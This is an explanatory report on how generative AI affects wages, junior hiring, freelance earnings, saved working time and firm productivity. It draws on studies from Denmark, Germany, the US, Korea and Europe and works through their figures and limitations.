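The advisers did not change their plans to hire or dismiss people. They expected each tax clerk to bring in more money per hour but planned to raise wages only slightly more than before.

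The wage and profit percentages apply to different amounts of money. Suppose a firm pays €400,000 in wages and makes €300,000 in profit. An extra 0.3 percent on wages is €1,200, and an extra 2.6 percent on profit is €7,800. Employees would get about 13 cents of each extra euro that goes to wages or profit.

Tax advisers are in an unusually good position to keep the gain. The law fixes many of their fees and limits competition, so a firm that works faster can serve more clients without having to cut its prices. In a more competitive industry, customers would probably get more of the gain and owners less. But tax clerks were also in a good position to ask for raises, since there were more than 3.5 vacancies for every unemployed tax clerk in 2023. This makes the small planned raise more surprising.

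Brüll and colleagues mention a case in which similar employers actually received extra money. When Germany unexpectedly raised the fixed fees of architects and engineers, a 10 percent increase in fees raised the owners' net income by 8 percent, but their employees' wages did not rise. The extra income came from higher prices rather than higher productivity, so employees had no extra output to cite as a reason for higher pay.

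Random assignment makes it credible that the information changed employers' expectations. But the experiment does not show what employers will pay once they have the gains, especially if their clerks start getting better offers elsewhere. The institute's figures also include tasks that ordinary accounting software could already do, so the results concern automation in general, not just generative AI.

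Brüll and colleagues compare their findings with the Danish estimate that 3 to 7 percent of productivity gains reach wages. The comparison is limited because the Danish figure came from workers' impressions and the German one from employers' plans. Still, neither workers nor employers seem to have expected much of a raise.

### Why pay may lag behind productivity

The timing of pay reviews cannot fully explain the lack of a detectable pay gain in the Danish study. Most workers in the study negotiate their pay once a year, so someone who started using AI in the spring of 2024 may have had at most one review by December. But people who had started by late 2023 did no better. Neither teachers, whose pay is largely set by national agreements, nor software developers, who negotiate directly with their employers, had a detectable gain.

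Workers may also keep their use of AI to themselves. Even at Danish workplaces that offered no encouragement, training or company chatbot, 41 percent of workers had used AI for work and 7 percent used it daily. A worker who tells the boss about the saved time might get a raise, but might also get more work. Still, users whose employers encouraged AI didn't earn more either. Those employers may not know how much time each person saves, so they may not know whom to reward.

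Some employers may not yet have made much money from AI to share with workers. Many workers in the Danish study had new tasks, such as checking AI output, writing rules for its use or fitting it into existing procedures. These tasks take up some of the time that AI saves. A gain on one task may also bring the employer little extra revenue, as with the programmers whose extra code led to few extra releases.

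Workers may also accept the same pay because AI makes their job easier or more interesting, a benefit that does not appear in their earnings. One in five Danish users said AI had increased their job satisfaction.

The most lasting obstacle to higher pay for AI users may be that almost anyone can use the same tools. A worker who is 3 percent faster with a chatbot has a weak case for a raise, since the employer can give the same chatbot to a colleague or a new hire. Workers who use AI well may still earn a premium if it takes skill that few people have. Otherwise, their pay will rise only if AI increases demand for the whole occupation, and employers would then have to pay non-users more as well.

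## Who gets hired and who loses work?

In the United States, the clearest decline in employment in jobs exposed to AI has been among people in their early twenties. This happened even though AI helped beginners more than experts in most experiments, which should make beginners more attractive to employers. Surveys of workers can miss this decline because they leave out people who were never hired.

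When AI makes beginners faster, their employer may need fewer hours of their work. Suppose a firm's junior staff do 100 hours of work a week. AI takes over 20 of those hours and makes the juniors 25 percent faster at the rest, so the remaining 80 hours of work now take them 64. Senior staff keep all their tasks and become 10 percent faster, so their 100 hours of work now take about 91. The juniors' speed improved more, but the firm needs 36 percent less of their time and only 9 percent less of the seniors' time. Juniors keep their hours only if the firm sells more or gives them work that seniors used to do. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) give much the same explanation in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*.

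### Fewer jobs for 22- to 25-year-olds

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, a company that runs payroll for other firms. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using GPT-4's ratings of how much of each task a language model could do.

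Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed occupations now employ 89 young people for every 100 in 2022, which is 19 percent fewer than the 110 they would have if they had kept pace with the rest.

Older workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 percent in the two most exposed groups. Across all ages, employment grew by 6 percent in the whole sample and 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there is no sign of mass job losses.

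Employers mostly cut hiring rather than existing staff. After 2022, the rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell at least as much in occupations highly exposed to AI as in those with little exposure. The people who lose are therefore mostly applicants, who can't bargain for a share of a firm's gains because they don't work there.

How people use AI seems to matter too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records of conversations with Claude to distinguish occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those where they mostly work alongside it. Employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on handing tasks over. This link was weaker among older workers. Working alongside AI had no significant link with young people's employment and a small positive one for workers over 40.

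The researchers suggest that AI most easily replaces codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, while experienced workers also have knowledge gained through practice. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge. But this pattern is not significant once the researchers account for the share of graduates in each occupation, so it may just reflect a weak job market for graduates.

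### What the August 2026 revision changed

In the November 2025 version of the payroll study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported a 16 percent relative fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations, with little change in pay. They compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, which removes the effect of shocks to the whole firm. The new 19 percent figure is not adjusted this way, so the two figures are not directly comparable. By the new measure, the gap grew from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026.

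The researchers also improved how they match job titles to occupations and filled in some missing titles, which affected about 30 percent of the sample. The simple comparison changed little, but the within-firm estimates became more sensitive to the choice of method. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they say this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

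The revision reports that AI exposure predicted young people's employment even before language models spread, whereas the 2025 version said it had not meaningfully done so. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell about 30. The end of the pandemic boom can explain the first 13 points of that fall but not easily the other 17, because relative employment had already returned to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and kept falling.

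Among young workers, employment growth since 2022 was 18 points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The gap halves to 9 points after accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation. This adjusted gap is more accurate if employers want fewer graduates for reasons other than AI, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic, but it leaves out part of AI's effect if AI replaces what people learn at university.

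The gap between 2022 and 2024 was also much smaller in national data. It was 13.2 points in the ADP sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the smaller gap could be due to chance. Large firms are overrepresented among ADP's clients, and the study's main sample leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period. The 19 percent figure may therefore not apply to the country as a whole.

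### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

The payroll study compares occupations, so it cannot show whether the firms that hired fewer young people were the ones using AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger studied this using online résumés from 65 million workers at more than 280,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. These adopters were 3.7 percent of the firms but had about 16 percent of the jobs.

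From 2015 to 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at firms that adopted generative AI as at other firms. It began falling at adopters in early 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9 percent lower relative to other firms. Senior employment kept growing. Adopters hired fewer juniors, and the juniors they already had became less likely to leave. Junior employment fell more among graduates of mid-ranking universities than among those from the most or least prestigious ones.

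Hosseini and Lichtinger also tested their explanation of the beginner puzzle. Adopters' advertisements for junior jobs increasingly left out easy tasks that AI can do, but did not replace them with harder tasks that had belonged to senior staff.

The decline began only months after ChatGPT came out, when few firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger think employers may have cut hiring because they expected AI to do the work later. If so, some young people missed out on jobs because of productivity gains that employers had not yet made. The jobs could return if employers were too optimistic about AI.

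Humlum and Vestergaard found that early-career jobs also declined in exposed occupations in Denmark, but the firms adopting AI did not drive the decline. Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of adoption. The Danish measure includes any workplace that encourages chatbot use, and these workplaces employ 43 percent of workers in the 11 occupations. The American measure covers a small group of mostly large firms that sought specialists to change how the firms work. Letting staff use a chatbot probably threatens junior jobs less than rebuilding a process around AI.

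The American adopters may also have cut junior jobs for reasons unrelated to AI. The Danish result is good evidence that workplaces don't typically stop hiring beginners after they start using chatbots. It does not rule out a wider effect of AI on hiring, since firms that have not adopted it may also be hiring less.

Sweden has seen a similar decline, also mainly through slower hiring, according to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. Young Swedish women were more affected than young men because more of them work in exposed jobs such as payroll and administration.

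### Interest rates, over-hiring and outsourcing

Iscenko and Millet (2026), two economists at Google, argue that the decline started too early for AI to be the main cause. According to Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026), they date its start to several months before ChatGPT's release and blame the Federal Reserve, which raised interest rates by more than 5 percentage points from March 2022. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that they also found that advertisements for junior and senior jobs in occupations highly exposed to AI had fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. Google has an interest in the answer because it sells AI, but the timing is a real problem for the claim that AI was the main cause.

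Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, partly agree. They found that the decline within firms became significant only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. But they doubt that interest rates explain the rest. Exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than occupations such as construction, and accounting for this sensitivity barely changes the 18-point gap. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. However, their measure of sensitivity uses pre-2020 data and mainly captures effects on goods-producing industries, so it may understate how much higher rates hurt office hiring.

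A general hiring slowdown also hurts young people most, because many of them are looking for a first job. The St. Louis Fed's *It's (Still) the Business Cycle* (2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" market in which young adults' employment rate has fallen relative to that of prime-age workers since April 2023. This explains why young people did worse than older workers, but not why those in AI-exposed occupations did worse than other young people. That may be because exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later and depend on current hiring. But the payroll researchers found a similar gap in jobs that require no degree, and among 18- to 21-year-olds.

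Over-hiring by technology companies during the pandemic explains little of the gap in the payroll data. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the estimated gap, and leaving out technology firms reduces it only slightly.

Outsourcing is harder to dismiss as an explanation for weak junior hiring in jobs exposed to AI. Employers that have learned to manage people remotely can hire abroad, and may find it harder to train beginners. But young people's employment also grew more slowly in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. Other research, based on online profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this result in payroll data.

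AI has probably contributed to the decline since 2024. The main evidence is that the losses are largest where people hand work over to it, but no study has established how much of the decline it caused.

### Freelancers after ChatGPT

Freelancers sell directly to clients, usually one job at a time. A client who can get the same text from a chatbot can stop buying immediately, and one who knows that AI has made the work easier can ask for a lower price on the next job.

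In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou report that freelancers in more exposed occupations on a large online platform had 2 percent fewer contracts and earned 5 percent less after new AI tools came out in 2022. These figures suggest that earnings per contract fell by about 3 percent, because clients either paid lower prices or bought smaller jobs.

A good record did not protect freelancers, and the best may have lost more than others. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release about the published study, says that each additional 1 percent of past earnings was associated with a further 0.5 percent fall in jobs and a further 1.7 percent fall in monthly income. Taken literally, this means that someone who had earned 10 percent more than a competitor would lose an extra 17 percent of income. That is hard to reconcile with an average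 loss of 5 percent, so the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

Skill compression could explain the result. If AI lets an average writer produce nearly the same text as an excellent one, clients have less reason to pay the excellent writer's rate. But skilled freelancers do not lose more in every kind of work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for novices fell in work where AI complements people. They also found that demand fell 20 to 50 percent for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, while demand for AI-related work rose.

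A study of nearly two million job postings from July 2021 to July 2023 found larger losses than Hui and colleagues did. Postings for writing and coding fell by 21 percent after ChatGPT's release, and those for image work fell by 17 percent, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has caused a massive drop in demand for online digital freelancers*. Many postings never lead to a hire, so a fall in postings is not the same as a fall in contracts.

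The Hustle's *AI is coming for your online freelance jobs* puts the fall in freelance jobs for writers at 30 percent and adds that pay on the remaining jobs rose slightly. Xinrong Zhu, one of the researchers, thinks pay rose because AI mainly took the shorter, simpler jobs. Such a rise need not benefit any freelancer, because average pay goes up if clients stop posting $50 jobs and keep posting $200 jobs at the same price.

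Clients are well placed to capture the gain in the freelance market. A shop owner who pays a freelancer $100 for product descriptions can save nearly all of that by using a chatbot, though doing so takes some of the owner's time. A freelancer who uses AI to write them twice as fast can keep the time saved until competitors with the same tool charge less. AI may also increase the number of competitors by making it easier to apply for jobs. The Hustle describes a business consultant who received 300 applications for two jobs and believed that ChatGPT had written more than 200 of them.

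Most employees have more protection than freelancers because employers cannot easily renegotiate their pay after every task. The freelance results are therefore a better guide to what happens when customers can switch quickly than to what will happen to office staff.

### Accounting clerks and inventory clerks

AI could also change which people are qualified for a job. Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect on pay and employment depends on which of a job's tasks a machine takes over. Their main example is the contrast between accounting clerks and inventory clerks from 1980 to 2018.

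| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, number employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
| Accounting clerks, real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, number employed | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, real hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic. This left accounting clerks with solving problems and reconciling difficult accounts, so fewer people qualified for the job. Inventory systems took over the calculations that had required training, leaving mostly counting and stocking, which more people could do.

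Multiplying employment by hourly pay gives a rough measure of an occupation's total pay. This total fell by about 5 percent for accounting clerks, although those who kept their jobs did well. Inventory clerks' total pay rose by about 140 percent despite lower hourly pay.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations. They measured the expertise in a task by how rare and specialised the words in its description are. Their essay *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026) reports that when the expertise an occupation required rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by 18 percent and its employment tended to fall. Losing tasks has a separate effect on employment, reducing it because there is less work for people to do.

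Other forces also affected accounting and inventory clerks. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that accounting clerks may have lost jobs because demand for bookkeeping was limited. Online shopping created a lot of warehouse work, which helps explain the growth in inventory jobs but not their lower pay.

The same task can be simple for one worker and skilled work for another. Autor and Thompson's example is basic coding, which is routine for a senior engineer but a specialised skill for a junior one. An AI that writes basic code therefore leaves the senior engineer with more demanding work but takes over the skill that made the junior engineer valuable. In theory, less skilled people could then enter the junior job at lower pay, provided enough other work remained in it. Hosseini and Lichtinger, however, found that junior jobs were losing tasks without gaining new ones.

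An AI assistant that gives support agents their best colleagues' answers is closer to the inventory case. It lets more people do the job well, which should increase employment and lower pay, unless AI also takes over the chats.

As with programmers, hiring fewer juniors could eventually make experts scarcer and strengthen their claim to the productivity gains. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) argues that if AI reduces juniors' access to the best firms and mentors, fewer of them will acquire the expertise that AI complements. Each firm has little reason to train beginners to prevent this, because other firms can hire them once they are skilled.

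### Do employers adjust pay or jobs?

The findings of the payroll study and the Apollo study conflict less than they appear to. In the payroll study, young people's employment fell and base pay barely changed. Edlich and Slok found lower pay and no significant effect on total employment in the Apollo study.

The Apollo study combines workers of all ages, and people aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10 percent of the payroll sample. If an occupation employed 19 percent fewer workers in this age group and the same number of everyone else, its total employment would fall by less than 2 percent, a change the Apollo estimate is far too imprecise to detect. The overall estimate also hides differences between groups, since the same study found a significant fall in employment in service occupations.

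Hiring fewer juniors can also hide a fall in pay by raising the average. Suppose an occupation has 10 juniors earning $50,000 and 90 seniors earning $80,000, an average of $77,000. If employers hire two fewer juniors, the average rises to about $77,550 without anyone getting a raise. This effect would make the Apollo study underestimate a fall in pay, so it cannot explain why that study found a fall and the payroll study did not.

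To avoid this problem, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked separately at people who stayed with the same employer. These workers' real base pay grew more slowly in exposed occupations at all ages, but the difference was small compared with the gap in young people's employment. Starting pay for young new hires had no clear link with exposure. The payroll data therefore support only a weak version of the Apollo result.

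Base pay also leaves out bonuses, commissions, overtime, tips and company shares. Employers could have cut these without the cuts appearing in the payroll study's data, and they matter most in the well-paid jobs that are highly exposed to AI.

凤凰网科技 reports that the Dallas Fed found no direct link between AI exposure and pay overall, but did find possible pressure on pay in occupations that require little experience.

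The results for whole industries are more positive than those of either study. Makridis and Johnston used records covering more than 95 percent of US employers through 2024. Employment was 3.9 percent higher and hourly pay about 1 percent higher in industries one standard deviation more exposed to AI. They explain that an industry can grow while some of its occupations shrink, because new firms open and workers move to other jobs. But these gains began in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Makridis and Johnston attribute them to earlier AI tools, although the pandemic boom in office work could have produced a similar pattern.

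The payroll study better shows how employers have adjusted so far, because it follows individual workers and separates them by age. Employers can stop filling vacancies immediately, but cutting the pay of existing staff may drive away people they want to keep. Pay could still fall later, once employers have had time to change what they offer.

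## Do workers keep the time they save?

Workers can benefit from AI without a raise if they finish earlier, take longer breaks or hand it the dullest parts of the job. Someone who earns $1,000 for 40 hours of work and learns to do the same work in 38 earns $26.32 per hour worked instead of $25, although their pay records look the same. The two spare hours are worth less if the worker has to stay at their desk and appear busy.

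Surveys suggest that workers keep some of the time AI saves them, but how much is uncertain. Employers can take that time back by asking for more work.

### What Korean workers reported

Suh and Oh, economists at the Bank of Korea, ran their survey in May and June 2025. They asked people about the time saved on each task and about output relative to a pre-AI level of 100. They also asked how many hours people spent at work and how many of those hours they actually worked, excluding breaks and idle time.

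About 37 percent of workers had used AI for work in the previous week. On average, AI had cut these users' working time by 3.8 percent, which comes to 1.4 percent across all workers. About half of users had saved little or no time, while a few had saved more than 20 percent. About 70 percent of a typical user's time savings came from a single task.

The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, which is close to zero. Users also spent 1.3 percentage points more of their work time on leisure. Suh and Oh think workers mostly took the gain as leisure because many have fixed quotas and so have little reason to produce more.

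People who saved more time also reported a larger rise in job satisfaction, even when their output had changed by the same amount. A 10 percent time saving was associated with a rise of about 0.4 points on a scale from −5 to 5. But people who like AI may exaggerate both the time it saves and how happy it makes them.

### Did the saved time really become leisure?

The near-zero correlation is weaker evidence of leisure than it seems. Suppose AI cuts the time two people each need to write a report from four hours to two. One still writes one report a week and says that AI saved two hours and left output unchanged. The other writes two reports in the same four hours and says that AI saved no time but doubled output. The correlation could therefore be low even if many workers had used AI to produce more.

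Recall error could also lower the correlation, because people had to remember how long their tasks took before AI. If only half the variation in each answer reflected real differences between workers, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as 0.2. Random errors of that size could hide a weak relationship but not a strong one.

Another problem with the output answers is that 36.1 percent of users said their output had fallen. If they were doing the same work faster, it would have stayed at 100. Of those reporting a fall, 40.4 percent said they were not yet used to AI. Others may have misunderstood the question.

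The rise in leisure is more direct evidence. For someone who spends 40 hours a week at work, a rise of 1.3 percentage points is about 31 minutes, while a 3.8 percent saving is at most 91 minutes. If both figures describe the same users, leisure on the job accounts for a third of the saved time or somewhat more. The rest may have gone to tasks that workers didn't list or to shorter days. The 31 minutes is uncertain because the researchers surveyed people only once and had no earlier record of their breaks.

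### Time that goes into other work

In Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish survey of 11 occupations, 85 percent of chatbot users said they put saved time into other job tasks. This conflicts with the Korean result less than it appears to, because the figure is a share of people, not of hours. Someone who spends half of a saved hour on other work and half on a break could be among the 85 percent. Respondents may also be reluctant to report taking breaks.

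Some of the other work exists only because of AI. At Danish workplaces with an AI initiative, about 17 percent of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots, compared with about 8 percent at workplaces without one.

Other polls suggest a different split. *Computer-Based U.S. Workers Report Higher Work Demands After AI Use* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a poll of 1,068 Americans in which only 26 percent of AI users put saved time into extra work. *Research shows workers are using AI to get away from their desks* (Royle, 2026) reports that people get back about 30 minutes a day and use the time for errands and exercise. Hubstaff and Zoom, which both sell workplace software, commissioned this research. "Extra work" also sounds like more than the job requires, whereas "other job tasks" could mean the rest of the to-do list.

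AI may even lengthen the working day. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) compared 2022 with 2023 using a US government survey in which people record how they spent one day. Weekly work time rose by 3.75 hours more in an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure to generative AI than in one at the 25th, and weekly leisure fell by 3.85 hours more.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that AI makes an hour of work more valuable and helps employers monitor effort. In data on AI more broadly from 2004 to 2023, they also found that greater exposure was associated with longer hours, especially where a few employers dominate local hiring or where firms face strong competition for customers. Workers with few employers to choose from can't easily demand shorter days, and when firms compete strongly, customers may receive most of the gain.

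But the 3.75-hour difference is too large for ChatGPT alone to explain. If a third of workers in the more exposed occupation had used AI in 2023 and nobody in the less exposed one had, each user would have needed to work about 11 extra hours a week to produce that difference. The study measures exposure to AI, not use of it, so other changes in office work after the pandemic could have produced part of the difference. Danish records show no change in the hours of actual AI users, although the records may miss unpaid evening work.

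Work can also become more intense without taking longer. Hamilton's *Has AI at Work Freed Up Your Time* summarises a study in which Ranganathan and Ye followed 200 workers at a US technology company for eight months. The workers took on a wider range of tasks and did more of them at once, and their work became more demanding. This may be less common elsewhere. Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that most of the frequent AI users in a Gallup survey noticed no change in mental effort, though they spent less time searching and writing.

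### An office assistant at 66 firms

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot that used office software's records of what people did, which don't depend on memory as surveys do. Copilot works inside Microsoft's email, meeting and document programs, where it can summarise a long email thread, draft a reply or list what people agreed in a meeting. Three of the four researchers worked at Microsoft.

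The trial ran between September 2023 and October 2024 with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Half of them, chosen at random, got Copilot for six months. The median worker with access used it in 39 percent of weeks, and average use ranged from 6 percent of weeks at one firm to 75 percent at another.

The table shows the effect of having access and the estimated effect of regular use, meaning use in at least half of the weeks.

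| Measure | Before | Effect of access | Effect of regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, hours a week | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Email outside working hours, hours a week | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Working time in blocks of 30 minutes or more without email, hours a week | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Online meetings, hours a week | 5.2 | None detected | None detected |
| Documents completed a week | 0.76 | None detected | None detected |
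| Hours from start to completion of a document with several authors | 288 | −42 | −73 |

Regular users spent 31 percent less time on email but replied to about as many threads as before. The 31 percent figure is too high if occasional users also saved time, because the calculation attributes the entire saving to regular users.

People finished documents with several authors sooner when they had Copilot, but the 288 hours include nights and weekends, so the 73-hour reduction does not mean they saved 73 hours of work. Copilot had no clear effect on documents that people wrote alone.

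Dillon and colleagues think meetings didn't get shorter because workers need their colleagues' agreement to shorten them, whereas they can change how they handle email on their own. For the median worker, only about 12 percent of close colleagues had Copilot. The half of the sample with more such colleagues didn't spend less time in meetings either, but even in that half, most colleagues didn't have Copilot.

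A companion report, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), offers another explanation. If AI takes good notes, meetings become more useful, and people may do more of their brainstorming in them.

The trial cannot show what people did with the time they saved on email, because the researchers didn't observe the content of anyone's work. They call the blocks without email "concentration time", but an hour at the gym during the working day would count too. Time spent on email outside working hours fell by about 18 minutes a week for people with access and 50 minutes for regular users. This is the best sign that workers kept some of the time they saved, unless they did other work in those hours.

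### Who saves the most time?

The workers who save the most time tend to already earn more. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 20,275 US workers in the summer of 2026. A third said AI saved them at least an hour a week. The 9 percent who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

Fifty-nine percent of workers with a graduate degree saved at least an hour, compared with 20 percent of those who had only finished high school. Much of this gap arises because more of the first group used AI for work at least monthly (74 percent, compared with 30 percent of the second). The researchers recruited people online without drawing a random sample, so these percentages may be inaccurate.

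Senior people may also find it easier to keep the time they save, because a manager who finishes early can often go home, while a clerk with fixed hours has to stay. Cawley (2026), in *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day*, reports that most ordinary workers don't agree with their bosses that AI has shortened the working day.

### Why the free time may not last

An analyst who used to write 10 reports in 40 hours may need only 32 hours with AI. If the manager notices and raises the target to 12 reports, the analyst needs 38.4 hours and keeps 1.6 of the 8 saved. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and it gives workers a reason to hide how much they can do.

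A one-off bonus may not be enough to make the analyst reveal the gain. If the analyst values free time at $10 an hour, the new target costs them $64 a week, and a $300 bonus covers less than five weeks. The employer would do better to promise not to change the target for a year, provided the analyst believes the promise.

Many workers say their employers have already started asking for more. In workplaces where almost everyone uses AI, 66 percent of workers told Lazer and colleagues that their employer had expected more work from them since AI became available, compared with 25 percent where only a few people use it. Managers probably notice saved time more easily when everyone has the same tool. But demanding employers may also push their staff to use AI, so widespread use may not be what raised expectations. In the Hubstaff poll, 46 percent of AI users said they were expected to handle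 more after they started using it.

Employers cannot always reclaim the time workers save. They may not have enough extra work to assign, and workers with good offers elsewhere can leave. An employer without extra work can still choose not to replace people who leave, as many support centres do, and divide their tasks among the remaining staff.

### Hiding AI use from the boss

Some workers hide their AI use because they worry that their bosses would give them more work. According to eMarketer's *AI at work*, 30 percent of those who keep it secret have this worry. Another 30 percent fear that their jobs would be cut or reduced, and 29 percent fear that their skills would seem less valuable.

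Estimates of how many people hide their use of AI vary widely. Briefly's *Researchers asked almost 50,000 people how they use AI* reports that 57 percent of employees in an international survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne had hidden it and presented AI-generated content as their own. In HRreview's *UK workers 'hide AI use and fear its social implications'*, a third of more than 1,500 British workers said they did not tell bosses or senior colleagues about it. About three quarters of the US office workers in Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* were open with their manager and colleagues. The surveys measured different things, and someone who once passed off an AI-written email as their own may otherwise be open about using AI.

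Workers also have reasons to hide AI use besides keeping free time. Atlassian, which sells workplace software, had nearly 1,000 people rate an imaginary colleague. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for an important project if the colleague admitted using AI, even though the work was identical. A worker could hide AI use to protect their reputation and still spend every saved minute on more work. None of these surveys measured how much free time workers kept by hiding their AI use.

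Secrecy can also reduce the total gain. A worker who has found a good way to use AI can't teach it to colleagues without revealing it, and the employer can't provide training or a better tool for something it doesn't know about.

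## How much do the firms that adopt AI gain?

About nine in ten executives say AI has not changed their firm's sales per employee over the past three years, according to *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). A European study estimates that AI raises output per worker by 4 percent, but its definition of AI includes technology much older than chatbots. In experiments at an online retailer, one use of AI produced larger gains in sales. Few studies measure profit, so it is hard to tell how much of the gains adopting firms have captured.

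### From faster tasks to profit

A firm can speed up a task without producing more per worker, produce more without selling more, and sell more without making more profit. Suppose a translation agency has sales of $1 million a year, and its translators spend half their time on first drafts. AI cuts that time by 20 percent, which frees 10 percent of their working hours. They use a little under half of the freed time for extra jobs, so the agency produces 5 percent more with the same staff. To sell the extra translations, it lowers its prices by 2 percent, and its sales rise by $29,000. AI subscriptions and training cost $20,000, so its profit rises by $9,000, from $100,000 to $109,000.

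| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Time spent on a first draft | −20% |
| Output per worker | +5% |
| Sales | +2.9% |
| Profit | +9% |

Profit grows by a larger percentage than sales only because it was much smaller to begin with. If subscriptions and training cost $35,000 instead, profit falls by 6 percent, even though the translators work just as fast.

Researchers often have to measure labour productivity as sales per worker because they don't know how many units a firm produced. They would record a 2.9 percent gain at this agency and miss most of what its customers gained from the lower prices.

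### A 4 percent gain at European firms

Adopting AI raised firms' labour productivity by an estimated 4 percent and did not reduce employment in the short run, according to *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026). The study linked a European Investment Bank survey to the accounts of about 12,000 non-financial firms in the European Union and 800 in the United States.

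Successful firms can more easily afford AI, so simply comparing adopters with other firms would be misleading. The researchers therefore matched each European firm with American firms of the same size and sector that had similar investment, innovation, management and financing. They used the share of those American firms that had adopted AI to predict adoption at the European firm.

Suppose 40 percent of the American firms that resemble one group of European firms use AI, compared with 20 percent of those that resemble a second group. Suppose also that, among the European firms, AI adoption is 10 percentage points higher in the first group than in the second, and average productivity is 0.4 percent higher. If AI explains the whole productivity difference, the additional adopters gained an average of 4 percent (0.4 divided by 0.10).

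A good year at a Spanish firm cannot change how many American firms use AI, so this method removes one source of error. In a passage quoted in a reader comment on Slashdot's *Study of 12,000 EU Firms Finds AI's Productivity Gains Are Real*, the researchers also argue that American firms work under different rules and policies, so their adoption should not reflect European conditions. But something else, such as better ordinary software, could be making the same kinds of firms more productive on both continents. The sample also includes only 800 American firms, so some of the adoption rates are probably based on very few firms.

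The 4 percent is not an estimate for generative AI, because the survey question covered "big data analytics and AI". A factory that predicts breakdowns from sensor readings could count as an adopter even if nobody there had used a chatbot.

Aldasoro and colleagues attribute the 4 percent gain to capital deepening, meaning each worker has more equipment, software or other capital to work with. The cost of that capital offsets at least part of the gain. Suppose payments for capital take up 30 percent of a firm's output and extra capital explains the whole gain. Capital per worker would then have risen by about 13 percent (4 divided by 0.3). At the usual rate of return, that much extra capital costs about 4 percent of output, which equals the gain. Workers produce more, but total factor productivity hasn't changed, and nothing is left over for owners, workers and customers to divide.

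The gains went mainly to medium and large firms. Large firms were also more likely to use AI. Among firms with more than 250 employees, 45 percent used it, compared with 24 percent of those with 10 to 49. According to Slashdot, the gains were larger at firms that spent more on training or on software and data. Small firms may have less money for these. But firms that train their staff well may also be better managed in other ways.

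### Did AI raise wages at these firms?

Workers at the adopting firms earned more, but the evidence that AI caused this is weaker than the evidence that it raised productivity. *AI adoption, productivity and employment* states in its abstract that AI adoption "increases" labour productivity, but only that workers at adopting firms "earn higher wages". Firms that pay well may be more likely to adopt AI, as Yotzov and colleagues found in their own survey.

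The European wage result is compatible with rent sharing, but average wages would also rise if adopters hired fewer juniors. Showing rent sharing would require comparing the same workers' wages before and after adoption. heise online's *Economically significant* reports that employees benefited only in some cases, and that the researchers warn their results may not last. In the Danish pay records, total wages did not rise at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use.

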